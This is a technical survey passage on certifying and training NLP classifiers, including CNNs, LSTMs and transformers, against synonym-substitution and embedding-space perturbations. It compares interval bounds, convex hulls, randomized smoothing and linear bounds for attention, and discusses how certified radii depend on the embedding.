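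Certified training lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 81% for the CNN on IMDB, and from 83% to 79% for the bag-of-words classifier on SNLI. The certified CNN reached only 86% even on its training reviews, and making the network deeper or wider didn't help. Training also took two to four times as long per pass through the data. However, computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took only 5 seconds, while the search took over three hours.

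A certificate covers only the replacements on its list. Jia and colleagues used a language model to remove replacements that fitted the context badly. Such a filter removes 65% of the candidates on average. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, also ran the search without the filter, and the accuracy of a CNN with certified training fell to 70.9%, below the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues had certified for the filtered list.

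### Limiting the number of replacements

Huang and colleagues certified classifiers against up to δ replacements per sentence. A box is too large for this limit because it also contains the sentence in which every word has changed. They instead treated each whole sentence as a point and took all versions that differ from the original in one word. They then moved each point to δ times its distance from the original and took the convex hull of the moved points. For δ = 2, a sentence with two replacements is the midpoint between two of the moved points, so the hull contains it.

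A linear function over a hull has its maximum and minimum at the corners, so the values at those corners are enough to compute exact bounds for the first layer. Later layers use boxes instead. The layer that Jia and colleagues add works for the same reason, but it handles one word at a time.

On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, with synonyms from the Paraphrase Database and up to three replacements, Huang and colleagues could check every version of every test sentence. Certified training gave the highest accuracy in this check, 76.5%, compared with 69.8% for normal training and 71.6% for data augmentation. On the unaltered sentences, certified training was less accurate (81.7%) than normal training (84.8%) and data augmentation (85.4%). The gains are smaller than on IMDB, where many more replacements are possible.

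They also compared embeddings by replacing the classifier's GloVe vectors with counter-fitted ones. In GloVe, synonyms can lie far apart, which makes the hull large, and multiplying the distances by δ enlarges it further. With the counter-fitted vectors, the share of sentences with a certificate rose by up to 33.2%, with the largest gain for a normally trained classifier and one replacement. Accuracy in the complete check also rose, so the counter-fitted vectors made the classifier more robust as well as making its robustness easier to prove. Accuracy on unaltered sentences fell slightly.

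### Training inside the convex hull

Bounding a deep network's output over a hull is difficult, so Dong and colleagues instead train the classifier on points inside the hull, which are easy to find. Each point is a weighted average of the permitted words' vectors, and they use a gradient search to look for the weights that disturb the prediction most. Most weighted averages are not the vector of any word, so the search includes a penalty that favours putting nearly all the weight on one word. This penalty raised a CNN's accuracy on IMDB from 61.6% to 75.7% under PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from WordNet.

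ASCC-defense reached 79.0% accuracy with an LSTM on IMDB under Alzantot and colleagues' search, compared with 64.7% for Jia and colleagues' box. It was also more accurate on unaltered reviews, at 82.5% compared with 76.8%. With a CNN, its advantage under the search was smaller, at 78.2% compared with 75.0%. On SNLI, the box gave slightly higher accuracy on unaltered text. A tighter region therefore seems to help most where interval bounds are loosest. However, ASCC-defense does not prove that synonym replacements cannot change a prediction.

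ASCC-defense also trains the word vectors. To test whether these vectors make other classifiers robust, Dong and colleagues put them into new classifiers, held them fixed and trained the rest normally. Under the search, an LSTM on IMDB reached 73.4% accuracy with these vectors and 7.9% with GloVe, while a CNN reached 72.0% and 8.6%. On unaltered reviews, the LSTM was less accurate with the trained vectors (84.1%) than with GloVe (88.5%). Most of the protection therefore came from the embedding, presumably because training had moved permitted replacements closer together in the directions that affect sentiment.

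Zhou and colleagues' method, Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble, draws random points from the hull and combines them with a gradient search. In training, they enlarge the hull to include the synonyms of a word's synonyms, with smaller weights. To classify a text, they average the predictions for 16 random points. An LSTM reached 88.2% accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews, close to the 89.8% from normal training, and 77.2% under the unfiltered search. In a separate test, accuracy under the search fell by 45 points without the enlarged hull, and by 12.8 points when training updated only the original word's vector instead of moving the whole group together. This method also lacks a certificate.

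### Certificates from random replacements

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) provides a different kind of certificate, which does not use the distances between the classifier's vectors. It builds a smoothed classifier that replaces every word with a random member of a set chosen for that word, runs the original classifier on many such texts and returns the most frequent category. Changing a word to a synonym affects the result only by changing the set the random word is drawn from. If the two sets overlap heavily, the category frequencies can change only slightly.

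For each word x, let q be the smallest share of its set P that it has in common with the set of any permitted synonym. If every word may change, no category's probability can move by more than

Q = 1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_L

where L is the number of words. The certificate holds if the most probable category leads the next by more than 2Q. Suppose that three words have an overlap of 0.95 and all others an overlap of 1. Then Q is about 0.143, and the lead has to exceed 0.285. In a two-way task, probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35 are enough, but 0.64 and 0.36 are not.

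Ye and colleagues link words through chains of synonyms and fill P with up to 100 of the linked words, choosing those closest to the original. In a chain of fewer than 100 words, every word has the same set, so swapping one for another does not change the smoothed classifier's probabilities. This makes certificates possible even for long reviews. The embedding still affects the result, because counter-fitted GloVe vectors determine which words count as synonyms and how the linked words are ranked by closeness. The proof uses only the classifier's predictions, so it works for any architecture, including transformers, for which the interval rules above were not enough. Since the probabilities are estimated from random samples, the certificate holds with a chosen statistical confidence, and only for the smoothed classifier.

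On IMDB, Ye and colleagues certified 81.16% of reviews with a CNN and 87.35% with BERT. Jia and colleagues' method reached 79.74% in the same comparison, while their original paper reported 74.2% using different synonym lists. On Amazon reviews the figures were much lower, at 24.92% for Ye and colleagues' CNN and 14.00% for Jia and colleagues' method. Accuracy also depends on the size of P. With 20 words, the CNN had 88.47% accuracy on unaltered reviews but only 65.58% certified accuracy. With 1,000 words, the random replacements damaged the text so much that the two figures fell to 67.54% and 65.13%.

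*CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models and counts replaced words instead of comparing synonym sets. It keeps s of a text's n words at random, and the prediction depends only on those. If at most d words have been replaced, the chance that none of them is kept is at least C(n − d, s) / C(n, s), where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. With 100 words, ten kept and two replaced, this is about 0.81, so a category's probability can change by at most 0.19. The bound does not depend on how close the new words are to the old ones in an embedding.

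### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some of the newest work again uses distances in the classifier's embedding. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) calculate a growth bound matrix M, whose entry Mᵢⱼ is an upper limit on how fast output i can change with input coordinate j. If a replacement moves coordinate j by δⱼ, output i changes by at most Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ|. They train the classifier to keep the entries of M small. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) add a penalty on the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the outputs' rates of change vary.

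On its own, the first bound can be looser than a box. For the score x₂ − 0.18x₁, going from "good" to "great" moves the coordinates by 0.3 and 0.4, so the score can change by at most 0.18 · 0.3 + 0.4 ≈ 0.45. The bound applies in both directions, so the guaranteed minimum score is 0.02 − 0.45 = −0.43, compared with −0.03 for the box, although the replacement raises the score.

The figures in *S-GBT* are accuracies under three searches, measured only on texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the search, although both papers describe their main results as certified robust accuracy. *S-GBT* lists Bouri and Saoud's 84.3% on IMDB as accuracy under one of these searches, PSO. The table gives the PSO results in percent, with the growth bound matrix first and S-GBT second. The last column is the product of the other two and estimates the share of all texts that the classifier labels correctly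 both before and after the search.

| Dataset and classifier | Accuracy on unaltered text | Still correct after the search | Share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 90.2 / 79.4 | 84.3 / 92.3 | 76 / 73 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 89.6 / 88.4 | 84.3 / 92.4 | 76 / 82 |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 72.8 / 63.3 | 67.3 / 90.7 | 49 / 57 |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 73.0 / 66.4 | 68.6 / 89.8 | 50 / 60 |

The largest improvement that Bouri and colleagues report, 23.4 points for the CNN on Yahoo! Answers, is about eight points when measured as a share of all texts. For the CNN on IMDB, the added penalty leaves fewer texts correct overall. The LSTM on IMDB improves more clearly and loses little accuracy on unaltered reviews. These figures cannot be compared with the 74.2% of Jia and colleagues or the 87.35% of Ye and colleagues, which are percentages of texts that have a certificate.

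## Training and certifying against small changes to the vectors

The convex hull and the box are both built from a list of permitted words, whereas a ball of radius ε requires no list. Almost none of the vectors in the ball belong to a word. A simple formula approximates the point in the ball that most increases the loss, so the ball is convenient for training.

### Training on the worst nearby vectors

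Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, trained an LSTM classifier to keep its prediction when its word vectors shift slightly. Let s be all the word vectors of a text joined into one long vector, and let y be the correct label. The worst shift r is the one that lowers log p(y | s + r) the most while its length stays within ε. Finding it exactly is impractical, so Miyato and colleagues treat the function as linear close to s:

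log p(y | s + r) ≈ log p(y | s) + g · r

Here g is the gradient of log p(y | s) with respect to s. Among all shifts of length ε, the one that points directly against g makes g · r smallest, so the worst shift is approximately

r = −ε g / ‖g‖₂

Backpropagation computes g in a single pass. Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus the loss at s + r.

A network could make a shift of fixed length harmless by learning very long word vectors. Miyato and colleagues prevent this by normalising the embedding table. They subtract each coordinate's mean over the training texts and divide the result by that coordinate's standard deviation.

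After this step, we can say how large ε is. The vectors for IMDB have 256 coordinates, each with a variance of 1, so a typical word vector has a length of √256 = 16. Two words picked at random from the training texts are typically √(2 · 256) ≈ 22.6 apart. Miyato and colleagues found that ε = 5 worked well, where ε limits the total shift across the whole text. The average IMDB review has 239 words, so a shift of 5 spread evenly over them moves each word by only 5/√239 ≈ 0.32. Miyato and colleagues note that the shifted vectors don't correspond to any word, so they present the method as a way to make classifiers more accurate, not as a defence against attackers.

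On IMDB, the error rate fell from 7.39% to 6.21%. Random shifts lowered it only to 7.20%. In a space with 239 · 256 ≈ 61,000 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. Only about 0.4% of a random shift's length typically lies along the gradient, so the shift barely changes the loss.

A variant called virtual adversarial training penalises the difference between the classifier's predictions for s and s + r. This doesn't require labels, so the variant can also use unlabelled reviews. With 50,000 of these, the error rate on IMDB fell to 5.91%. On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short film-review snippets, the variant raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%, while the version with labels lowered it to 16.8%. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the variant did worse there because the labelled sentences were few and short, so they had too little influence compared with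 the unlabelled ones.

Training on shifted vectors also rearranged the embedding. After ordinary training on sentiment labels, "bad" was still the third-nearest neighbour of "good". With random shifts it was the sixth, with adversarial training the 19th, and with virtual adversarial training the 21st. The two adversarial methods increased the cosine distance between the words from 0.361 to about 0.46, and "good" dropped from fourth to 36th among the neighbours of "bad". Counter-fitting has a similar effect but needs a list of antonyms, whereas this training uses the sentiment labels to separate the words. If a small shift can turn "good" into something close to "bad", the loss at the shifted point is high, and moving the two words apart reduces it.

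In *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) wanted shifts that a person could read as changes of wording. For each word, they took the ten nearest neighbours and computed a unit vector dₖ pointing from the word to each neighbour. They restricted the shift to a weighted sum of these directions, Σ αₖdₖ, and used the gradient to determine the weights. They set ε to 15 instead of 5, but the two values are not directly comparable because their ε limits the size of the weights rather than the length of the shift.

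The restriction did little harm to accuracy and sometimes improved it. In Sato and colleagues' own runs, it lowered the error rate from 6.12% to 6.08% on IMDB and from 15.84% to 14.24% on Rotten Tomatoes. On DBpedia, where the task is to sort encyclopedia articles by topic, it raised the error rate slightly, from 0.92% to 0.99%.

The weights also show which replacement would raise the loss most. Sato and colleagues turned some shifts back into text by replacing the word that had moved most with the neighbour it had moved towards. The classifier changed its label for one review from negative to positive when "this sorry movie" became "that sorry movie". This is a failure, since the meaning is the same. In another sentence, with a positive label, the shift moved "better" towards "worse". Training then pushes the classifier to keep the positive label when the vector has moved part of the way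 to "worse", although the full replacement would probably reverse the sentiment. Directions towards real words are easier to interpret than arbitrary ones, but moving along them can still change the meaning.

### Why a radius means nothing without its embedding

Miyato and colleagues' normalisation deals with one case of a general problem. A network can compensate for any invertible linear change to its word vectors. Let T be an invertible d × d matrix. Replace every vector E(w) with E′(w) = T E(w), and have the network undo the change before it does anything else:

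N′(x₁, …, xₗ) = N(T⁻¹x₁, …, T⁻¹xₗ)

Since T⁻¹ cancels T, N′(E′(t)) = N(E(t)) for every text t. The two classifiers always give the same scores, so a search for harmful synonyms has the same result on both. But the distance between words u and v changes from ‖E(u) − E(v)‖ to ‖T(E(u) − E(v))‖.

Dividing a radius by the largest distance between any two words corrects for a change of scale, but not for uneven stretching. In embedding A from the three-word example, the classifier's score is x₂ − 0.05. Suppose T stretches the first axis tenfold, moving "good" from (1.0, 0.2) to (10, 0.2), "great" to (13, 0.6) and "bad" to (9, −0.1).

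| L2 distance | Embedding A | First axis stretched tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| "good" to the decision boundary | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| "good" to "bad" | 0.32 | 1.04 |
| "good" to "great" | 0.50 | 3.03 |
| "great" to "bad" (the largest) | 0.81 | 4.06 |
| Boundary distance divided by the largest | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The relative radius falls to a fifth, although the classifier is no less robust to changes of wording. The boundary depends only on x₂, so the stretching moves the words apart without moving "good" away from the boundary. A ball of radius 0.15 in the stretched space corresponds to a thin ellipse in the original space, extending 0.15 along the second axis but only 0.015 along the first.

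A matrix that mixes the axes can change which word is nearest to "good". The step from "good" to "great" is (0.3, 0.4) and the step from "good" to "bad" is (−0.1, −0.3). Because these steps point along different lines, some matrix T will give them any two lengths we choose. Normalising each coordinate rules out stretching along the axes, but we can still mix the axes and then normalise again. The argument applies only to a classifier that has already been trained. Training on balls of radius ε in the two spaces would produce different classifiers, because the same ε allows different shifts.

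Some comparisons stay the same after the change. The straight line from "good" to "bad" crosses the boundary exactly halfway in both versions of the embedding. The convex hull of a set of words also moves with the words, so a proof that holds over the hull before the change holds after it. Balls are not tied to the vocabulary in this way, so readers can interpret a certified radius in terms of wording only if they also have the distances to actual words in the same embedding.

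### Linear bounds for attention

Transformers are harder to certify than the networks that Miyato and colleagues trained. In an attention layer, the model computes a query and a key for each word, multiplies queries by keys, and uses a softmax to convert the results to weights that determine how much each word's representation depends on the others. A change to one word can therefore affect the calculation at every position and change both factors of a product at once.

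In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed what they describe as the first certification method for transformers. The method bounds each number in the network from below and above with two linear functions of the shifted word vectors, instead of with an interval. This preserves some of the dependence between numbers that intervals lose. In the earlier example of subtracting one copy of x₁ from another, linear bounds give exactly 0.

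A linear function is easy to minimise over a ball. On an L2 ball of radius ε around x₀, the lowest value of λ · x + b is

λ · x₀ + b − ε‖λ‖₂

For "good" in embedding A, the score x₂ − 0.05 has λ = (0, 1), so its lowest value is 0.15 − ε. The certificate holds for any ε below 0.15, which is the true distance to the boundary. In a transformer, the bound on the correct category's lead over the other is only approximate. A binary search finds the largest ε for which the bound stays positive.

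Products need a bound of their own. Suppose a query coordinate q lies between q_L and q_U, and a key coordinate k lies between k_L and k_U. Neither q − q_L nor k − k_L can be negative, so their product can't be either. Multiplying out gives a linear lower bound:

qk ≥ k_L q + q_L k − q_L k_L

The same reasoning gives an upper bound. Shi and colleagues bound the exponentials and the division in the softmax similarly and pass the results to the next layer. As with intervals, the errors accumulate with depth.

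*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) tracks dependence differently. Its method, DeepT, represents the possible values at each stage as a zonotope, a shape defined by a centre plus weighted noise terms. Different numbers in the network can share a noise term, so errors that cancel in the real network can also cancel in the bound. Ordinary zonotopes let each noise term vary independently between −1 and 1, which suits boxes, and DeepT extends them to L1 and L2 balls. The paper reports average certified radii 28 times as large as those of the previous best method.

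Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, went back to Shi and colleagues' linear bounds and improved the one for products. Starting from the upper limits instead of the lower ones gives another valid bound:

qk ≥ k_U q + q_U k − q_U k_U

If q and k both range from −1 to 1, the original lower bound on their product is −q − k − 1 and the new one is q + k − 1. At q = k = 1, the true product is 1, the original bound gives −3 and the new one gives 1. At q = k = −1, the product is still 1, but the two bounds swap values. Any weighted average of the two is also a valid bound, and Liu and colleagues choose the weight separately for each product. Their faster version uses a simple rule to pick one of the two bounds. The slower version adjusts all the weights by gradient descent until certification succeeds or time runs out.

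Liu and colleagues tested ten classifiers on SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and Yelp reviews, with L1 balls around a single word. For one-layer networks, the certified radii were about the same as with Shi and colleagues' method. For six-layer networks, the slower version of Liu and colleagues' method certified radii up to 3.6 times as large, and for TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT with four layers, up to about 2.7 times as large. The slower version took 974 seconds on average for a six-layer SST network, compared with 11 seconds for Shi and colleagues' method. The faster version took 13 seconds and certified radii up to 1.8 times as large as Shi and colleagues' method did. Because Shi and colleagues' method was the baseline, the factor of 3.6 does not show that Liu and colleagues' bounds are tighter than DeepT's.

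An exact calculation would show how loose the bounds are. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) finds the smallest harmful perturbation for transformers that use sparsemax, an alternative to softmax. Liu and colleagues describe this approach as exact but less scalable.

### How the certified radii compare with distances between words

For each position in a sentence, Shi and colleagues report a certified radius and the L2 distance to the nearest word that changes the prediction, which they found by trying every word in the vocabulary. The radius of the largest safe ball lies between these two values. The table gives averages over ten correctly classified sentences of at most 32 words, with one word's vector allowed to move.

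| Dataset and layers | Certified radius | Nearest word that changes the prediction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |
| SST, 1 layer | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST, 2 layers | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
| SST, 3 layers | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |

On Yelp, the certified radius shrinks to about a seventh as the network goes from one layer to three, while the distance to the nearest harmful word hardly changes. Most of the decline therefore probably comes from looser bounds rather than from greater fragility in the deeper networks. Interval propagation did far worse, certifying average radii of less than a billionth for three layers. These networks were trained in the ordinary way, without the certified training that made intervals work for Jia and colleagues. Shi and colleagues' average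 radius for the three-layer Yelp network was 0.035 when two word vectors could change at once, in sentences of at most 16 words.

On the three-layer Yelp network, a radius 15 times as large would already reach a word that changes the prediction. DeepT's average factor of 28 must therefore come largely from networks or distance measures for which the earlier bounds were even looser.

The table gives no distances between synonyms. A certificate protects against a synonym only if the synonym's vector lies inside the ball, and a synonym can be nearer or further away than the nearest harmful word. The radius of 0.483 is not comparable with the limit of 0.5 that Alzantot and colleagues set for synonyms, because that limit applies to counter-fitted vectors and these networks have their own embeddings. Liu and colleagues suggest that a certified ball removes the concern about synonym attacks within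 it, but they acknowledge that such a ball may contain few meaningful words. They propose using their method with regions built around meaningful words instead.

Bonaert and colleagues also certified classifiers directly against synonym replacements, allowing every word in a long text to change to any of its synonyms. They certified a high share of the texts, in cases where checking every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. They used the same bounding method as for balls, so the technique does not limit researchers to balls.

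Even small radii can help show which words matter. Shi and colleagues divided each word's certified radius by the length of its vector and treated the word with the smallest result as the most important. They tested this ranking on 100 SST sentences, using human sentiment labels for single words, which run from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive). The words ranked most important were on average 0.57 away from the neutral label of 2, compared with 0.47 for words chosen by the size of the gradient. The difference was larger for the words ranked least important, which were on average 0.01 away from neutral with their method and 0.40 with the gradient. However, the ranking also depends on the embedding, because stretching an axis changes both the radii and the vector lengths, so it can change the order of the words even though the predictions remain the same.

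### Which vectors the radius refers to

A transformer typically adds a position vector to each token's vector, to mark the token's place in the text, and then normalises the result. A certificate is the same whether the ball is defined before or after the position vector is added. The transformer adds the same vector p to the original token's vector and to that of any replacement, so p cancels in the difference: (E(u) + p) − (E(v) + p) = E(u) − E(v).

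Layer normalisation changes the distances between vectors by different factors, because it subtracts each vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which gives vectors of different lengths similar lengths. Shi and colleagues placed their balls around the word vectors that enter the transformer. They removed the division by the standard deviation from their networks, which made the bounds tighter and left accuracy about the same. Liu and colleagues did the same for their standard transformers, so both sets of results are for slightly simplified models.

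Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, certify a radius much further inside the network. WARP repairs a trained classifier that fails on certain texts, such as those altered by TextFooler. It adjusts the weights of the dense layer just before the final classification layer, so that the listed texts get the right label and a set of other texts keep theirs. Each repaired text then receives the radius

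ε* = gap / (2L)

where the gap is the correct category's lead in score over its closest rival. L is the product of the largest factors by which the last two weight matrices can stretch a vector. With a gap of 2 and L = 10, the radius is 0.1.

Hsu and colleagues call the vector at the centre of this ball an input embedding, but it is the input to the repaired layer, which comes after all the attention layers, and not a word vector. A radius of 0.1 there could correspond to a large or tiny shift in the word vectors, depending on how much the earlier layers amplify the shift. If those layers stretch distances by at most a factor K, moving the word vectors by up to 0.1/K is safe, but the WARP certificate doesn't include a value for K. Its radii therefore can't be compared with those of Shi and colleagues.

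Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, perturbs the token vectors after layer normalisation and certifies one attention head of GPT-2 at a time. The certificate limits how far that head's output can move in a chosen direction, but does not guarantee the prediction of a whole classifier. The work is relevant to the table of radii because it examines how much of a certificate's weakness is due to the method. Methods that bound one operation at a time add up the worst cases, even when no single input could produce them all at once. Ataei's method treats the operations in a head jointly. On every head of GPT-2 small, its bound was tighter than that of CROWN, the kind of linear propagation that Shi and colleagues adapted, typically by a factor of four to twenty.

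Ataei also proves that the difficulty of finding a head's exact worst case depends on the perturbation set. If the query can vary and each token can lie anywhere in a box, the problem is NP-hard with as few as two tokens, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. If tokens can only be swapped for replacements on a list, the exact worst case can be computed efficiently.

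## Measuring the safe radius under different embeddings

Shi and colleagues measured each classifier's certified radii in a single embedding, so their results do not show how a different embedding would affect the radii. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues trained CNNs and LSTMs on word vectors of several kinds and sizes, then estimated how far a word's vector could move before the prediction changed.

La Malfa and colleagues used two sentiment datasets, IMDB and SST, and two topic datasets, AG News with four categories and NEWS with seven. The task-trained vectors came from the Keras library and had between 5 and 100 dimensions. The distributional vectors were GloVe, with 50 or 100 dimensions, and GloVeTwitter, which was built from Twitter messages and had 25, 50 or 100. They left the networks untuned because they wanted to measure ordinary classifiers.

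### Bounding the radius from both sides

The maximal safe radius is the distance from a text to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. If only the words at certain positions I may move, it is the largest ε for which

prediction(x′) = prediction(x) for every x′ with ‖x′_I − x_I‖ ≤ ε

while all other words keep their vectors. In embedding A from the three-word example, the maximal safe radius of "good" is 0.15.

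This distance is very hard to compute in a real network. Many networks consist of ReLU units, and inside a ball some of these can switch between returning 0 and passing on their input. With 50 such units there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of states, more than 10¹⁵, and the network is a different linear function in each. Finding the nearest boundary point for one combination is easy, but every known method can face a huge number of combinations in the worst case. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proved that even approximation is hard: unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a certified L1 radius within a factor of about ln n of the true one, where n is the number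 of neurons. This factor is about 9 for 10,000 neurons.

La Malfa and colleagues therefore computed a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the largest radius they could certify with linear relaxation, the approach that Shi and colleagues adapted for transformers. For example, if the input z of a ReLU lies between −1 and 3, linear relaxation bounds the output between the straight lines 0.75z and 0.75z + 0.75. For the CNNs they used *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018), which handles convolution, pooling and general activation functions. For the LSTMs they used *POPQORN* (2019), which extends the technique to recurrent networks. They adapted both tools by holding the coordinates of all the other words fixed.

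The upper bound comes from a search over real words. Any replacement that changes the prediction proves that the radius is no larger than the distance to that replacement. In embedding A, swapping "good" for "bad" gives an upper bound of 0.32, about twice the true radius. The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree in which each branch at the first level stands for replacing one word, and each branch below it for replacing one more. At a branch, it tries 1,000 replacements from among the nearest neighbours and records the largest drop in the classifier's confidence. It then expands the branch with the highest value of

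Q/N + 0.5 · √(2 ln N′ / N)

where Q measures the drop in confidence, N counts the visits to the branch and N′ the visits to its parent. The second term directs the search towards branches it has rarely tried. A filter discards replacements whose part of speech does not fit the sentence.

The filter does not check whether a replacement preserves the meaning of the text. Successful replacements included "China" to "U.S." in a technology story and "art" to "graffiti" in "this is art paying homage to art". In "it's not horrible just horribly mediocre", the search replaced "horrible" with "gratifying" and "horribly" with "decently", and the label changed from negative to positive. Such replacements give valid upper bounds on the radius, but the changed label is not always a mistake by the classifier.

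### The certified radius falls as dimensions are added

The table gives lower bounds on the safe radius for CNNs on SST when one word's embedding may change. Each bound is an average over 100 texts, or about 2,500 words. The last column shows the radius divided by what La Malfa and colleagues call the diameter of the embedding space.

| Embedding | Dimensions | Accuracy | Certified L2 radius | Share of diameter |
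|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | 5 | 75.0% | 0.623 | 0.278 |
| Keras | 10 | 75.6% | 0.449 | 0.141 |
| Keras | 25 | 75.7% | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Keras | 50 | 81.1% | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| Keras | 100 | 81.8% | 0.023 | 0.002 |
| GloVe | 50 | 82.4% | 0.053 | 0.007 |
| GloVe | 100 | 83.3% | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| GloVeTwitter | 25 | 76.3% | 0.065 | 0.013 |
| GloVeTwitter | 50 | 82.6% | 0.059 | 0.008 |
| GloVeTwitter | 100 | 82.3% | no value | no value |

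For the last row, La Malfa and colleagues print 0.0 in their main results, but the radius is missing rather than zero. Their appendix marks the entry "NaN", meaning that the computation returned no number.

On IMDB with 10-dimensional Keras vectors, La Malfa and colleagues certified regions around certain words that were larger than the whole embedding space, proving that no replacement from the vocabulary, synonym or not, could change the label. That is reasonable for one word in a hundred-word review, but in a three-word review, the same certificate for "good" would mean that replacing it with "bad" leaves the label unchanged.

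La Malfa and colleagues conclude that robustness falls by one to two orders of magnitude in high-dimensional embeddings. They suggest that this is because adversarial perturbations are inherently related to the dimension of the input space, but a lower bound on robustness could also fall for other reasons.

One reason the safe radius shrinks so much as a share of the diameter is that the diameter grows with the number of dimensions. After rescaling, every coordinate runs from 0 to 1, so the diameter is the diagonal of a d-dimensional cube, √d. It grows from 2.24 at 5 dimensions to 10 at 100, whether or not any two words lie at opposite corners. The radius for the Keras embedding fell 27-fold, from 0.623 to 0.023, while its share of the diameter fell about 120-fold. If a network with 100 coordinates ignored 95 of them and otherwise behaved like one with five, it would have the same radius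 as the smaller network, but that radius would be a 4.5 times smaller share of the diameter.

For the ready-made vectors, this division sometimes accounts for the whole decline. On IMDB, GloVeTwitter's certified radius was 0.168 at 25 dimensions, 0.143 at 50 and 0.177 at 100, while GloVe's was 0.133 at 50 and 0.127 at 100. On NEWS, GloVe's radius rose from 0.013 to 0.018. The Keras vectors do show a large fall on IMDB. Their radius rose from 1.358 at 5 dimensions to 2.134 at 10, but was down to 0.310 at 100.

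Dividing by the diagonal is fair only if the distances between words grow at the same rate as the diagonal. La Malfa and colleagues ran the search with two embedding sizes only on NEWS. Going from 50 to 100 dimensions lengthens the diagonal by 41%, but the average distance to the nearest harmful replacement grew by 33% for GloVeTwitter and by only 9% for GloVe.

The proof may also become looser as the number of dimensions grows. La Malfa and colleagues describe the tools as propagating a box around the ball, and the corners of the box are √d times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. For example, a linear score with a lead of 0.5 and a weight vector of length 1 has a true L2 radius of 0.5 in any number of dimensions. If the weights are equal, a proof over the box certifies a radius of 0.5/√5 ≈ 0.22 with five coordinates and 0.5/√100 = 0.05 with a hundred. If the L2 certificates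 depend on such boxes, this could explain up to another factor of 4.5, leaving a sixfold fall on SST unexplained. Errors in later layers could loosen the proof further.

Even the exact radius can shrink without any change in how a classifier handles words. In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) note that a single harmful vector that belongs to no word can limit the size of a safe ball, even if every real word further out is harmless. They call robustness over such balls "ill-posed" for language. About 88,000 words fill a 5-dimensional cube much more densely than a 100-dimensional one. More dimensions probably leave more directions in which the network was trained on no words and its predictions are arbitrary.

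The large safe radii of weak classifiers are poor evidence for small embeddings, because a classifier that gave every text the same label would have an unlimited safe radius. This objection applies to the Keras results on AG News, where accuracy was only 41.4% with 5-dimensional vectors, compared with 77.9% with 100-dimensional ones. It does not apply to the Keras results on IMDB, where accuracy stayed between 77.8% and 78.9%.

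Because the search uses actual words, it could in principle show whether the fall is real. La Malfa and colleagues say it confirms the trend, but the results they list do not support that. On NEWS, one replacement was enough to change the label of 96.5% of texts with 50-dimensional GloVe and 89.7% with 100-dimensional GloVe. For GloVeTwitter, the figures were 90.9% and 89.7%. When the search could replace two, three or four words, it succeeded on between 92.7% and 100% of texts, and neither dimension was consistently better. For the Keras vectors, they list search results only at 50 dimensions, so how much of the steepest decline reflects real fragility remains unknown.

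### Task-trained and distributional vectors

La Malfa and colleagues also compared different kinds of embedding. They argue that embeddings make a classifier more robust if they group words by output category, for example by placing positive words together, than if they group words by context, which puts "good" near "bad". The table shows the results at 50 dimensions. Both distances are shares of the diameter, which is the same for all nine rows. The "nearest harmful word" column averages only over words for which the search found a replacement that changed the label.

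| Dataset and embedding | Accuracy | Certified radius | Nearest harmful word | Texts changed by one replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Keras | 78.0% | 0.055 | 0.058 | 6.0% |
| IMDB, GloVe | 75.8% | 0.018 | 0.055 | 39.7% |
| IMDB, GloVeTwitter | 75.2% | 0.020 | 0.047 | 47.0% |
| SST, Keras | 81.1% | 0.004 | 0.063 | 52.2% |
| SST, GloVe | 82.4% | 0.007 | 0.054 | 81.1% |
| SST, GloVeTwitter | 82.6% | 0.008 | 0.047 | 78.1% |
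| AG News, Keras | 69.2% | 0.002 | 0.056 | 50.0% |
| AG News, GloVe | 89.2% | 0.005 | 0.062 | 22.4% |
| AG News, GloVeTwitter | 87.7% | 0.007 | 0.048 | 21.4% |

On IMDB, the Keras vectors do better on both the certificate and the search. On AG News they do worse on both, though the classifier is also far less accurate there, so its predictions are probably closer to the decision boundary. The SST results are puzzling because the Keras vectors have the smallest certified radius, yet the search changed the label of fewer texts with Keras (52.2%) than with GloVe (81.1%).

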